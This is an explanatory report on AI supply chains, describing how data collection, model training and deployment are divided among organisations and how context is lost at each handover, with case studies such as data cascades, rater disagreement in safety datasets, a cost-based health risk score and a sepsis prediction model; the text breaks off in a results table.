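# Splitting AI development between data collection, model creation and model use: the safety problems and why the split is hard to undo

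## What are the stages of building an AI system, and why do different people do them?

Most artificial intelligence (AI) systems in use today are computer programs that have learned a task from examples, and making one takes three kinds of work. In data collection, people gather, select, clean and label the examples. In model creation, engineers design a model, which is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. They train it by tuning those numbers until its outputs fit the data, and then test it. In model use, somebody builds the model into a product or procedure, and it starts to affect people. In the early decades of the field, one team usually did all of this. Now the work mostly passes between separate organisations that supply each other with data, models and services. Researchers call this network the AI supply chain.

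### A transcription app and its makers

*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an app that transcribes and summarises doctors' appointments. One firm trains a large language model, which learns to produce text from a huge body of existing text. This is called a base model because it has no particular purpose yet and many organisations can adapt it or build on it. Two unrelated hospitals assemble records of their own patients. The app company then trains the base model further on the hospitals' records so that it picks up how clinicians write. Further training on a smaller, more specialised dataset is called fine-tuning. At least four organisations have contributed to the app, not counting the suppliers of computing power or of the text used to train the base model.

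Suppose a clinic buys the app. The firm that trained the base model is the model maker. A deployer is anyone who puts a model to use, whether or not they change it first, so the app company and the clinic are both deployers. Data workers collect, label or rate data, often through a contractor. Here they might be freelancers who check transcripts against recordings. Other sources use some of these words differently. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) uses "deployer" only for firms in the middle, such as the app company, and calls the clinic a user, whereas the European Union's AI Act calls the clinic the deployer.

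Upstream means closer to the raw data, and downstream means closer to the people the finished system affects. The hospitals that supplied records are upstream of the app company, and the clinic's patients are furthest downstream. The direction is not always clear. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) note in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* that providers of AI services often draw on data from their customers' applications, so a clinic could supply data to the firm that provides its AI service.

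Some chains form without anyone planning them. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, describe a camera system that detects people at the perimeter of a power plant. It might begin as research published by academics who never hear of the plant. Other developers turn the research into a trained model in a free software library, a systems integrator retrains the model to suit the plant's equipment, and the plant's own staff may adapt it again.

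Problems are easier to raise when the people on both sides of a handover share an employer. If a new version of the base model started leaving drug names out of summaries, an app team whose company also owned the model could take the problem to the model team. Hopkins and colleagues point out that such teams avoid the communication barriers between organisations. A separate app company might have no remedy except to change supplier. Hopkins and colleagues define this dispersed control formally. Let *v* be the app's model and *h* the procedure that makes *v* from its upstream parts. Control is dispersed if those parts could change in such a way that no replacement for *h* would restore *v*'s old behaviour. Companies also have internal barriers, though lower ones. A technical lead at a virtual-reality firm told Widder and Nafus that programme managers acted as a "buffer" between engineers and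 users.

### How the work came apart

In early machine learning, a single organisation, and often a single researcher, did everything from gathering the data to evaluating the model, according to Hopkins and colleagues. Experts in the same organisation labelled the data, and *Human participants in AI research* (2023) adds that these experts were often the researchers themselves, with some help from students and professional annotators.

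A medical program from Leeds suggests how that closeness helped, and what people gained by giving it up. In 1971 its makers tested it on patients with acute abdominal pain in a surgical unit of their own city's infirmary. The diagnosis it ranked highest was right in about 92% of 304 cases. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) reports on the program's later use by more than 250 doctors at eight centres. The program's own accuracy there was 68.2%, or a little over 70% after adding the cases that doctors had thought too obvious to enter. Adams and colleagues thought the lower results were understandable, because the first study had involved registrars, who are fairly experienced, and theirs involved more junior doctors. That may well be right, but the trial could not separate the effect of seniority from the other differences between one unit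 and eight centres.

The wider release still helped a lot. The first doctor to see a patient made the correct diagnosis in 45.6% of cases before the program arrived and in 65.3% afterwards. In four of the hospitals, Adams and colleagues tried to find out which part of the package was responsible. Structured forms for recording symptoms raised accuracy from 45.7% to 56.7% without any computer, and forms and computer together raised it to 64.8%. More than half of that improvement came with a change in how doctors collected data. These are before-and-after comparisons, so other changes may have contributed, but they illustrate that a model is only one part of a working system.

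Data collection was the first part of the work that researchers handed to others. Collecting and labelling thousands or millions of examples is expensive, and shared datasets saved researchers from doing it themselves. The best known is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. According to *Data Engineering for Everyone* (2021), researchers at Princeton first tried to find 100 images by hand for every word in WordNet, a large database of English words, and estimated that the job would take practically forever. They instead paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to sort tens of millions of images. This still took years, according to *A Survey on Data Collection for Machine Learning* (2018). ImageNet helped to start the boom in deep learning, the training of models with many layers. Crowdsourcing became the normal way to label data because it was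 faster and cheaper and could grow to any size.

Anyone could now train a model on pictures that other people had chosen and labelled. *Bringing the People Back In* (2020) argues that the negotiations, norms and assumptions behind a dataset often disappear as it is made, leaving no archival record. The paper proposes research into the history of datasets, so this claim is more a starting point than a measured result.

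Some years later, training was also divided among different groups. As models grew, researchers who could not afford to train large ones from scratch began adapting existing ones to new tasks, using transfer learning methods such as fine-tuning. Companies then began to sell parts of the training process as a service. Hopkins and colleagues recount that the change sped up sharply after 2022, because general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini gave businesses a base model good enough to rely on. Typically, a very large dataset is now used to train a base model, which is then adapted into a specialised tool.

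### The case for dividing the work

Few organisations could build an advanced model alone. According to Cobbe and colleagues, it requires large amounts of relevant data, scarce expertise in training and testing, and a great deal of storage, computing power and network capacity. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and IBM have these resources and rent out access to their models. A customer's software sends data to the provider's computers and gets an answer back, and the customer pays per request. Small firms can build products on these models with little effort. Cobbe and colleagues mention exam-monitoring software for universities that repackages Amazon's facial recognition, and copywriting software that repackages an OpenAI model.

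Cost is the obvious reason. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2026) cites an estimate that training a model on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, costs over $100 million. Fine-tuning takes far less computing power. The estimate is rough and comes from Wikipedia, but even a tenth of that sum would be more than most hospitals and law firms could afford.

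The other reason is that different organisations hold different data. Qian and colleagues observe that base models often do poorly in fields like medicine and law because the relevant data is confidential, and that the organisations holding it cannot afford to train a base model. Fine-tuning lets them adapt an existing base model using their own data. For CoCounsel, an AI legal assistant, lawyers, other specialists and AI engineers refined about 30,000 legal questions over six months to use as fine-tuning data. A model maker without lawyers working on the data would have struggled to do that well.

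In the usual procedure, the two sides need to reveal little to each other. The model maker keeps the model on its own machines to protect the model's internal numbers. The specialised firm cleans its own data and uploads it to those machines, where the training runs and the finished model stays. The firm pays once for the fine-tuning, based on the amount of data, and then pays for use. It sells a product built around a model it cannot inspect, while the model maker hosts a model shaped by another firm's expertise.

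This division of work resembles modularity, which has been standard practice in software engineering since the 1970s. Modularity means building a system from parts that people can make and change without knowing how the other parts work inside. The computer scientist David Parnas gave the idea its classic form in 1972 under the name "information hiding". Each part's workings are hidden, and the rest of the system can use it only through an interface, a fixed set of ways to call on it. Widder and Nafus explain that this lets managers match people's skills to tasks and speeds up development, because no programmer has to keep the whole system in mind.

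The evidence that modularity helps is mixed even for ordinary software. Widder and Nafus cite studies in which modular programs needed fewer repairs and were easier to fix, and others in which having many small modules caused problems, some of them at the interfaces. Modularity is harder to apply to AI models, because training blends its ingredients in a way that assembling software does not. But specialisation has real benefits, and Hopkins and colleagues regard the growth of AI supply chains as a sign of a healthy industry, even though they document several problems with these chains.

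### The size of the network in 2026

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, November 2026) gives some idea of how far this has gone. The researchers started with 36 makers of large models and searched Google for news of each one's partnerships, deals and investments, month by month from November 2022 to October 2026. A language model then extracted every relationship it found in the more than 13,000 documents. The resulting map covers about 9,700 organisations. Stricter filtering, which among other things removed any organisation with fewer than three entries, left 4,520 organisations with some 37,000 links between them. The researchers checked 50 relationships by hand against the sources. Forty-five were correct in every respect, one had the wrong status, and four could not be checked, mostly because pages had vanished.

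In one entry, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, gets access to OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft. Scale AI, which sells data labelling, is listed as a supplier to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so four competitors have used the same contractor for training data.

Cen and colleagues acknowledge that public documents leave a lot out, including private deals. Their searches were in English and ran only from San Francisco, and press releases can overstate a partnership. About 80% of the relationships in a given month rest on one document. Coverage is densest around the 36 starting points. The map has 1,204 companies with model-related links and only 559 with data-related links, a gap that may reflect the method as much as the industry. Data workers hardly appear because the map counts organisations, not individuals.

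A more basic gap for safety is that the map traces the movement of goods and money but does not show whether knowledge moved with them. An entry can establish that Scale AI prepared data for Google, but not what instructions the data workers had, which cases they found doubtful, or how much of this reached the engineers who trained on the labels.

### What crosses at a handover

The missing item is context, which is what a person must know to use data or a model correctly, such as where it came from, what its labels mean, whom it covers and what its makers intended it for. For the transcription app, context would include which languages the two hospitals' patients spoke, and whether the doctors' notes record what happened during the visit or what an insurer needed to read. It would also include any proxy labels, which are recorded quantities that stand in for what one wants to predict. For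 example, a model maker might use the cost of a patient's care to measure illness because the records don't show how ill the patient was.

Reed and colleagues describe how knowledge about an AI system tends to be divided, with no party having all of it. The model maker knows the model's limitations and the ways it is known to fail, but not how people will use it. The firms that adapt the model are often smaller and less technically capable, yet they fit it to the settings where harm occurs. The organisation that uses the finished system understands its own use best, but may know nothing of the weaknesses that others found earlier. Reed and colleagues claim that each handover passes on a dataset or a model without all the knowledge needed to use it safely. That claim still needs testing, because their paper is a legal analysis that draws on earlier scholarship and does not measure how much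 knowledge is lost or how often the loss harms anyone.

Reed and colleagues give three explanations for why a risk stays hidden from the final user, and each needs a different remedy. First, a supplier may know of the risk and keep quiet, most likely for reasons of commercial confidentiality. Disclosure would solve this. Second, the supplier may not know it has created a risk, so it has nothing to disclose. Third, the risk may come from combining parts that are each harmless. Hopkins and colleagues describe a case of this third kind, which can easily be adapted to the app. Suppose the base model's training data already included one hospital's records. The app company, unaware of this, fine-tunes the model on the same records, and the model becomes overconfident about patients like that hospital's. Neither the app company nor the model maker has a reason to suspect a fault. Researchers use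 the term "data cascade" for a data problem that compounds in this way and causes harm or cost only later.

None of this yet proves that the split is to blame. A single team can forget why it labelled something as it did, and if *Bringing the People Back In* is right, much of the reasoning behind a dataset is lost before anyone hands the dataset over. A case against dividing the work would need evidence that handovers lose more than a single team would, and that the loss outweighs the benefits of specialisation.

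## What is lost between collecting the data and building the model?

Training data usually reaches a model maker as a set of files, such as photographs labelled by category, sensor readings with a time and place, or pairs of chatbot answers with the better one marked. Engineers can train a model on these files without knowing anything else about them. Much of the context stays with the people who gathered and labelled the data.

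Instrument settings are easy to lose. *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) describes an American wildlife project whose data collectors often forgot to reset a GPS app. The app then recorded once an hour instead of every five minutes, which made the data useless for the model.

Labels hide subtler choices. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, interviewed a researcher who had labelled trial transcripts for gender stereotypes, such as remarks that sexualised a woman. People in court keep interrupting each other, so the team had to decide whether a broken-up exchange counted as three remarks or one. They chose one, because labellers agreed more often about longer stretches of text. The researcher knew that the labels no longer recorded repetition, which matters because a claim that jurors hear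 five times has more effect than one they hear once. Anybody who later used the dataset to count such remarks would need to know about this decision. Harvey and colleagues also reviewed 132 papers on labelling and found that published studies leave out many decisions like this one.

Sometimes a whole group of cases is missing from the data and the model maker doesn't know. For *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) spoke to a manager who analyses car crashes using data recorded by the cars themselves. The worst crashes destroy the recording hardware, so their data is lost. A team can study 10,000 crashes and believe it understands them, while lacking the tenth that accounts for 95% of fatal accidents. A note attached to the data could not replace the missing crashes, but it could warn the model maker about them.

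Disagreement among labellers can also be lost. Three of the ten people Harvey and colleagues interviewed thought that some of their material was truly ambiguous, but their next step required a single answer for each item. Once a team has picked one, an item that split the labellers looks the same in the file as one on which they all agreed.

A team that labels its own data can at least ask the colleague who made the choice.

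### The data cascades study

Sambasivan and colleagues at Google Research produced the best-known evidence on the effects of these losses. Between May and July 2020 they interviewed 53 people who build AI for uses where mistakes can hurt someone, such as cancer detection, road safety and lending. In the transcripts, they found that 92% of these practitioners had met at least one data cascade and 45.3% had met two or more. Some cascades only wasted time, while others ended projects or harmed the communities that the systems served.

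The researchers sorted the cascades by cause. Many practitioners reported several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | All (53) | India (23) | East and West Africa (14) | US (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model met a messier, changing physical world | 54.7% | 56.5% | 42.9% | 62.5% |
| Engineers lacked knowledge of the subject | 43.4% | 47.8% | 57.1% | 25% |
| Engineers and their partners had conflicting rewards | 32.1% | 30.4% | 57.1% | 12.5% |
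| Organisations documented data poorly | 20.8% | 17.4% | 35.7% | 12.5% |

The most common cause of these cascades is training a model on clean data and then using it in messier conditions. For example, wind can move a traffic camera so that the model stops detecting violations, or a drop of oil can blur a microscope image and the model may mistake the blur for cancer. Cascades of this kind were the slowest to appear, taking up to two or three years, and almost always emerged when the system was already in use.

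The second cause is that engineers had to make decisions about data in fields they did not know well. They discarded records, corrected values and merged sources, and often consulted specialists only when the model performed badly. One practitioner in India was training a model to match insurers' past decisions on claims, but estimated that 10–15% of those decisions were wrong and had no way to correct them.

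In the study's poaching example, a practitioner in India built a model to predict where poachers might strike, but the team's data on past attacks left out most of them. A model trained on such data learns where people recorded poaching, which may be a poor guide to where poaching happens. Testing it on a held-back part of the same data would not expose the gap, because the unrecorded attacks are missing from that part too. After the team put the model to use, the patrollers who received its predictions objected that the locations were wrong. The team only then learned, through further work with the patrollers, how much data was missing.

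The patrollers were already short of resources, and following the predictions might have led them to concentrate on some areas and leave others open to poachers. Sambasivan and colleagues describe this as a risk and do not report that it happened. The example still matters because the people who could spot the error were there all along, at the end of the project where the model would be used. Other wildlife teams discovered late that they had never recorded basic facts, such as whether a person in the data was a villager, a wildlife professional or a poacher, or where the water sources were.

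The third cause was conflicting rewards, which arose because nurses, farmers and patrollers often collected data on top of their normal jobs. A health worker in India lost interest after noticing that careful work did not affect their salary of 3,000 rupees a month. In another Indian health project, 25–30% of recordings were under ten minutes, too short to analyse, and the team had to explain to the doctors why length mattered. A few field workers invented data. Higher pay did not reliably help, since it sometimes led people to collect too many examples of one kind.

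The last cause, poor documentation, is the closest to a pure handover problem. A robotics team in the US lost four months of medical data because the files lacked basic descriptions and its collaborators had changed the data's format without understanding the context. By contrast, a team studying fish farming had planned its data collection in advance and kept detailed field notes. A note of when the team had stopped for lunch later helped it diagnose a fault and save a large part of the dataset.

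### The low status of data work

Engineers win jobs and prestige by publishing new models, while improvements to data are hard to track and seldom rewarded. University courses mostly use small, clean datasets prepared by others, so graduates start work with little training in how to collect data or write instructions for labellers. Clients and funders are also reluctant to pay for data work, even though 74% of the practitioners in the paper had to collect data from scratch.

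All fifteen people interviewed for *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) reported problems with the accuracy or reliability of data. The paper concludes that companies often prioritize model development over data quality, even though data quality matters more to the result. In *Everybody knows what a pothole is*, Bennett, Catanzariti and Tollon (2025) connect labellers' low status with the loss of their knowledge. Engineers who believe that anyone can see what belongs in a picture treat labellers as interchangeable and have little reason to ask what the labellers noticed. Drawing on earlier research, Bennett and colleagues add that model designers rarely take labellers' concerns into account, because labelling often goes to subcontractors.

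### What the interviews can prove

The 92% is the share of interviewees who reported at least one cascade, not the share of AI projects that go wrong. Sambasivan and colleagues found participants through professional networks and personal contacts, and relied on what they remembered and chose to report. Because of the pandemic, the researchers could not watch anyone work. Their definition of a cascade is also broad enough to include a costly delay. They interviewed engineers, founders and academics, so they did not hear from the data collectors who forgot to reset the GPS app.

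A bigger problem is that the study has no comparison group of projects in which one team did everything, so it is hard to tell whether dividing the work is to blame. The most common sort of trouble, such as wind moving a camera, would affect a single team too. Only 11 of the 53 practitioners reported a cascade from poor documentation. Five of them were among the 14 working in Africa, where most had to gather new data through partners, and only two were among the 16 in the US, where most reused existing sources. That difference may matter, but the numbers are far too small to draw a conclusion from.

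The interviews show that such chains of events happen in many fields and on three continents, and they give a believable account of how. This evidence is useful even without a reliable estimate of how often they happen.

Six years later, between April and June 2026, Gopinath and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners at nine organisations, more than half of them in the car industry, where data practices are comparatively mature. They still heard about defects that passed through several stages, each of which looked correct, before anyone noticed. Teams could explain their own source, model or check, but often nobody was responsible for the chain that connected them. Some of these gaps were between teams, so putting all the stages inside one company does not automatically close them.

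Information can also be lost when a model checks the labels, which is a newer problem. One engineer's team labels road markings in three-dimensional laser scans. There are too many scans for people to check, so the team trains a first model on the labels, runs it over all the data, and sends back for correction any sequence where the model's output differs sharply from the label. This catches many mistakes, but the model learned from the same kind of labels, so it tends to repeat the labellers' consistent errors, and the check can miss them.

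This is also an interview study, with a small sample recruited partly by referral. It found the same kind of problem as the earlier study but provides no further evidence of how common that problem is.

### The people who rate chatbots' answers

After building a base language model, developers usually train it further on people's opinions of its answers. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters score answers or choose the better of two. Developers then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those judgements as a single number, and adjust the language model to produce answers that score highly. They use similar ratings to teach a model which answers are unsafe and to test whether it has learned this.

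Contractors often supply the raters. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes an open dataset for which two contractors, Scale AI and Translated, hired and managed the raters. The dataset's makers removed harmful, illegal and profane material before the rating began. This protected the raters, but it left little in the ratings about how to handle such material. A later user of the dataset would want to know about that gap.

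*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that "preference" data often comes from raters following a rubric somebody else wrote. For that study, 3,603 people in five countries gave their own opinions instead. The two kinds of rating can look identical in a file. A mark next to an answer may mean that the rater liked it, or that the rater thought the rubric favoured it.

Model makers disclose little that would help an outsider tell what was lost. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) examined what they publish, including Meta's 2023 paper on its Llama models. Meta described testing labellers on their writing, their grasp of the guidelines and their handling of sensitive topics. It did not say how many labellers there were or what backgrounds they had, and it is unclear whether the people who supplied preference ratings took the same tests.

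Working conditions also affect the ratings. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on labelling published between 2020 and 2025, reports that workers in poorer countries who fear going unpaid suppress their own reading of an item and guess what the client wants. The fear has some basis. Harvey and colleagues cite research in which managers treated every disagreement as a mistake and refused to pay large numbers of labellers, although disagreement on that scale more likely meant that the instructions were unclear or the task was impossible. Labellers who expect this have good reason not to report doubtful cases.

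Data workers have a harder time guessing what a client wants when they don't know who the client is. In *Labor Power and the Role of Subcontracting in the AI Economy*, Ahmad (2026) argues that layers of subcontractors, backed by non-disclosure agreements, keep workers from learning which company they work for. This is an opinion article and has no figures on how many workers this affects. Ahmad also mentions that more than 1,000 Kenyan data workers lost their jobs when Meta ended its contract with the labelling firm Sama. What they had learned about difficult cases was presumably lost unless someone had written it down.

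### What a majority vote throws away

When several people rate the same answer and disagree, a majority vote usually settles it. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, investigated the minority's reasoning. They used a dataset of 350 conversations between people and a chatbot. For each conversation, 123 raters had judged whether the chatbot's response was safe, and safety experts had supplied a reference answer. The researchers fitted a short set of readable rules to each rater's judgements. For example, a rule could mark a response unsafe if it contains a false claim and changes the subject. They then compared each rater's rules with rules fitted to the experts' answers.

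Some raters had misread the task and marked conversations unsafe because the user had written something harmful, even when the chatbot responded well. Others had understood the task but raised cases the policy did not settle. They considered it unsafe for a chatbot to dodge a harmful remark without challenging it, or to ask a friendly follow-up question about it. Judgments also differed between groups. Millennials, for instance, were more likely than older raters to object when a chatbot responded kindly to a flat-earth claim and changed the subject.

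A company should retrain raters who misread the task, rewrite the policy where it is vague, and decide openly whose values should count. A majority vote discards the outvoted ratings without showing which of these problems caused the disagreement. Oesterling and colleagues could separate the causes only because their dataset kept every rating and had an unusually large number per conversation. The buyer of an ordinary safety dataset, with one "safe" or "unsafe" label per answer, could not attempt the same analysis. Their rules only approximate what raters do, and the researchers warn against using a group's pattern to predict any one person's view.

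In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether the way raters' disagreements are handled affects the finished model. They had 1,095 people in the US and Germany rate chatbot answers on gender-related topics using five-point scales. Raters differed in 85.3% of cases, counting differences of even a single point. The researchers then fine-tuned seven models on the toxicity ratings, combining the ratings in several ways, and measured how much less toxic the models' output became.

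| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Take the majority vote | −0.158 |
| Use one rater, ignore the rest | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous cases | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than a majority vote did, though part of that advantage may come from having more training examples. Averaging the ratings did nearly as well, which suggests that a model maker can get most of the benefit from a single number per answer, provided the number reflects the dissenters. The models were fairly small, and another AI model scored their output, agreeing with human experts 85% of the time. Despite these limits, this is the best evidence so far that discarding disagreement among raters makes a model worse by its maker's own measure.

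The evidence from *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is weaker than it first appears. Twenty Malaysians judged whether chatbot answers to questions about local life were acceptable. Each question had three answers and three raters, and an answer's score was the share of raters who accepted it. For 79% of the 107 questions, a system that keeps only the highest-scoring answer would discard at least one other answer that two or more raters had accepted. *Hidden Consensus* gives the date of Malaysia's independence as an example. It could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

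But these raters accepted 65% of the answers they saw. If each had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of the questions would have had two or more answers with majority support, so the observed 79% does not by itself show that the discarded answers expressed distinct cultural views. The raters' written reasons are better evidence for that. Chua and colleagues also did not train a reward model. A reward model scores every answer, so a good second-choice answer is not necessarily lost.

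Some disagreement between raters is noise, but researchers rarely check whether a rater would give the same label twice. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language processing reported doing so. Filtering out erratic raters also changes which content gets labelled harmful. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that more inconsistent raters tended to judge content less harmful, a strong correlation (−0.65), so a dataset that includes them will lean towards calling things harmless. Counting only the most consistent raters changed the majority label for 17 prompts. A model maker can make that correction only if the dataset records who gave which rating.

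### Datasets put to uses nobody planned

Other datasets lose their context because people reuse them for a new purpose. RVL-CDIP contains 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories, such as letter, invoice and memo, and has become the standard test for programs that sort documents. The pages come from lawsuits against American tobacco companies and were originally compiled as evidence for court, not for machine learning. The researchers who turned them into a test in 2015 acknowledged that the categories overlapped but did not publish definitions for them.

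Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, wrote definitions for the labels and reviewed the whole collection. They judged about 10.5% of the labels to be wrong, from 1.5% of the résumés to 31.3% of the letters. Their definitions came more than a decade after the labels, whose original meaning is lost, so nobody can tell whether some of these errors are differences of opinion about what a letter is.

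The court cases also left identification codes on 92% of the pages. A program that used only features of those codes could name the right category 69% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. Larson and Leach also found sensitive personal data in nearly 16,000 documents, including 2,342 US Social Security numbers, so anyone who downloaded the collection to study page layouts received that data too.

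Many model makers find their data on Hugging Face, a website where people share datasets and models. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) checked 3,338 datasets and found that 96.5% had no licence file and 34.7% had no introductory description. A dataset without a licence file may still have a licence, because uploaders can select one as a tag on the dataset's page. But *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) points out that these self-reported tags may not reflect what the publisher intended. Researchers have designed standard forms called datasheets for recording a dataset's origins, but someone has to fill them in.

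Tracing a model back to its training data is even harder. Of the 1.9 million models on the site, only 7.1% had a tag naming the datasets used to train them. Audits that rely on these tags therefore cover only a small share of models, whose developers may be unusually careful. Buyers also cannot easily detect training data that someone has deliberately tampered with.

Even a dataset with a published description can mislead people who read only a summary of it. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) compared second-hand descriptions of safety datasets with the original papers and the files themselves. Two datasets that others had described as written by native speakers were machine translations from English. People had corrected the translations in one, and the makers of the other reported no corrections. For another dataset, a widely quoted claim of expert authorship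 applied only to the English source material. A model maker who trusted the summaries could mistake translated English for safety data written by local experts.

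## Why can a model pass its maker's tests and still do harm in use?

Before releasing a model, its maker usually runs it on examples held back from training and counts the mistakes. This should catch some of the faults that lost context causes, but a good score is evidence about only one task, on data like the test data. The deployer may have a different task, a different mix of patients or customers, or staff who respond to the model's output in ways its maker didn't plan for.

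*A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) uses the term "deployment bias" for the use of a model on a problem other than the one it was built to solve. In one of its examples, developers design risk scores for American criminal justice to predict whether a person will commit another crime, but judges may also use them to help set the length of a sentence. Even a perfect prediction of reoffending would not determine how long the sentence should be.

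They also describe the mismatch with functions, simplified here. A model *m* turns the recorded facts *x* about a person into a prediction *m*(*x*). Someone combines that prediction with other information *z* to reach a decision *d* = *u*(*m*(*x*), *z*), where *u* stands for the rules and habits of the place where the model is used. A maker that tests *m* measures only *m*(*x*), but *d* affects the person, and *u* differs from one courthouse or hospital to the next.

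*Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) compares judging a model to judging a drinking glass, which depends on who will use it. A good glass for a toddler is a poor one for serving wine. The researchers read 200 papers from leading conferences on language and image processing, 195 of which reported testing a model. Most of the common measures made little distinction between kinds of error, so a missed case could count the same as a false alarm. Few papers broke their results down by group. These habits may suit research, which often aims to compare learning methods, but they are risky when a company uses them to decide whether a product is ready.

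### Fewer ill patients, more false alarms

A test can mislead even if the task stays the same and only the people change. Suppose a model correctly flags 90% of people who have a disease (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90% of people who don't (its specificity). The maker tests it on 1,000 people, half of them ill. A clinic then uses it on 1,000 people, of whom only 20 are ill.

| | Maker's test (50% ill) | Clinic (2% ill) |
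|---|---|---|
| Ill people who get an alarm | 450 | 18 |
| Healthy people who get an alarm | 50 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 90% | about 16% |

The share of alarms that are right is *sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)), where *s* is the sensitivity, *c* is the specificity and *p* is the share of people who are ill. For the clinic, this is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.098).

The model is as accurate at the clinic as it was in the test, classifying 900 of the 1,000 people correctly. But the staff have to examine more than six people to find one who is ill, and after a few weeks they may stop hurrying. The maker could have calculated this ratio beforehand if it had known how common the disease was at the clinic, and so could the clinic if it had known that half the people in the test were ill.

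### Medical cost in place of illness

Many American health systems run programmes that give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so the health systems use risk scores to choose who gets in. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used commercial algorithm at a large academic hospital. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people in the US each year.

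The data came from insurance claims, which are filed to get bills paid. The algorithm used one year's claims to predict a patient's health care costs in the next, and its maker treated cost as a measure of how much care the patient would need. This proxy label is easy to defend, since sick people generally cost more. The hospital then used the score to allocate care, automatically selecting patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and referring those above the 55th to their own doctors for consideration.

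Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be considerably sicker to get the same score. Across the whole sample, Black patients had 58% more active chronic illnesses than White patients, but their care cost only 12% more. They made fewer outpatient visits and nearly twice as many emergency visits. The researchers attribute the gap in spending to unequal access to care. Patients who get less care have lower costs, and under this label lower costs meant lower scores.

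The researchers also simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A test against the maker's own label would not have exposed any of this. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) notes that models trained on this label predicted cost equally well for both groups. More data would not have helped either. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose hiring model undervalues women because it learned from people's ratings of candidates. The engineer adds many more women to the data, but the model does not improve because the new ratings are biased in the same way as the old ones. According to Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe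 at any AUC*, the developers in the hospital case were explicitly concerned about bias but failed to see that their choice of label was hiding it.

After hearing of the finding, the maker confirmed it on national data covering about 3.7 million patients. The maker and the researchers then tried a label that combined illness with cost. With this label, the excess illness among Black patients compared with White patients who had the same score fell by 84%. The experiment used past records, so it does not show how many hospitals later used a corrected version.

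The 2025 paper suggests that a check of this kind needs little data. It uses 1,024 patient records, balanced by race, to compare three possible labels: active chronic illnesses, avoidable costs and total costs. It reports that this sample, 3% of the data, was enough to identify the least biased label. That is encouraging for hospitals, but someone must still have recorded the illnesses and must think to compare the labels.

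### A sepsis alarm that followed the doctors

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American company that sells patient-record software, released a model that reads those records every 15 to 20 minutes and scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) report in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* that Epic had trained the model on pooled data from three health organisations that it did not name.

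In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test of the model on 38,455 admissions to the university's hospital, which was not one of the three. They used a common measure called AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gets 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers measured 0.63.

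The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%), even though it raised alarms for 18% of all admissions. Only 12% of the alarms were right. The model did flag 183 patients with sepsis (7%) whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, traced the gap to two of Epic's choices in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an account by the university's Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation. Epic had used billing codes to decide which patients had sepsis, although hospitals and departments bill differently. It had also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that doctors had recognised, at the time they recognised it. Singh considered Epic's definition imprecise and not the one that matters to patients, but he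 did not think Epic had made a mistake in its analysis.

Kamran and colleagues measured how much the timing matters. They took 77,582 admissions to the same hospital and calculated the results three times, each time leaving out more of the late predictions.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
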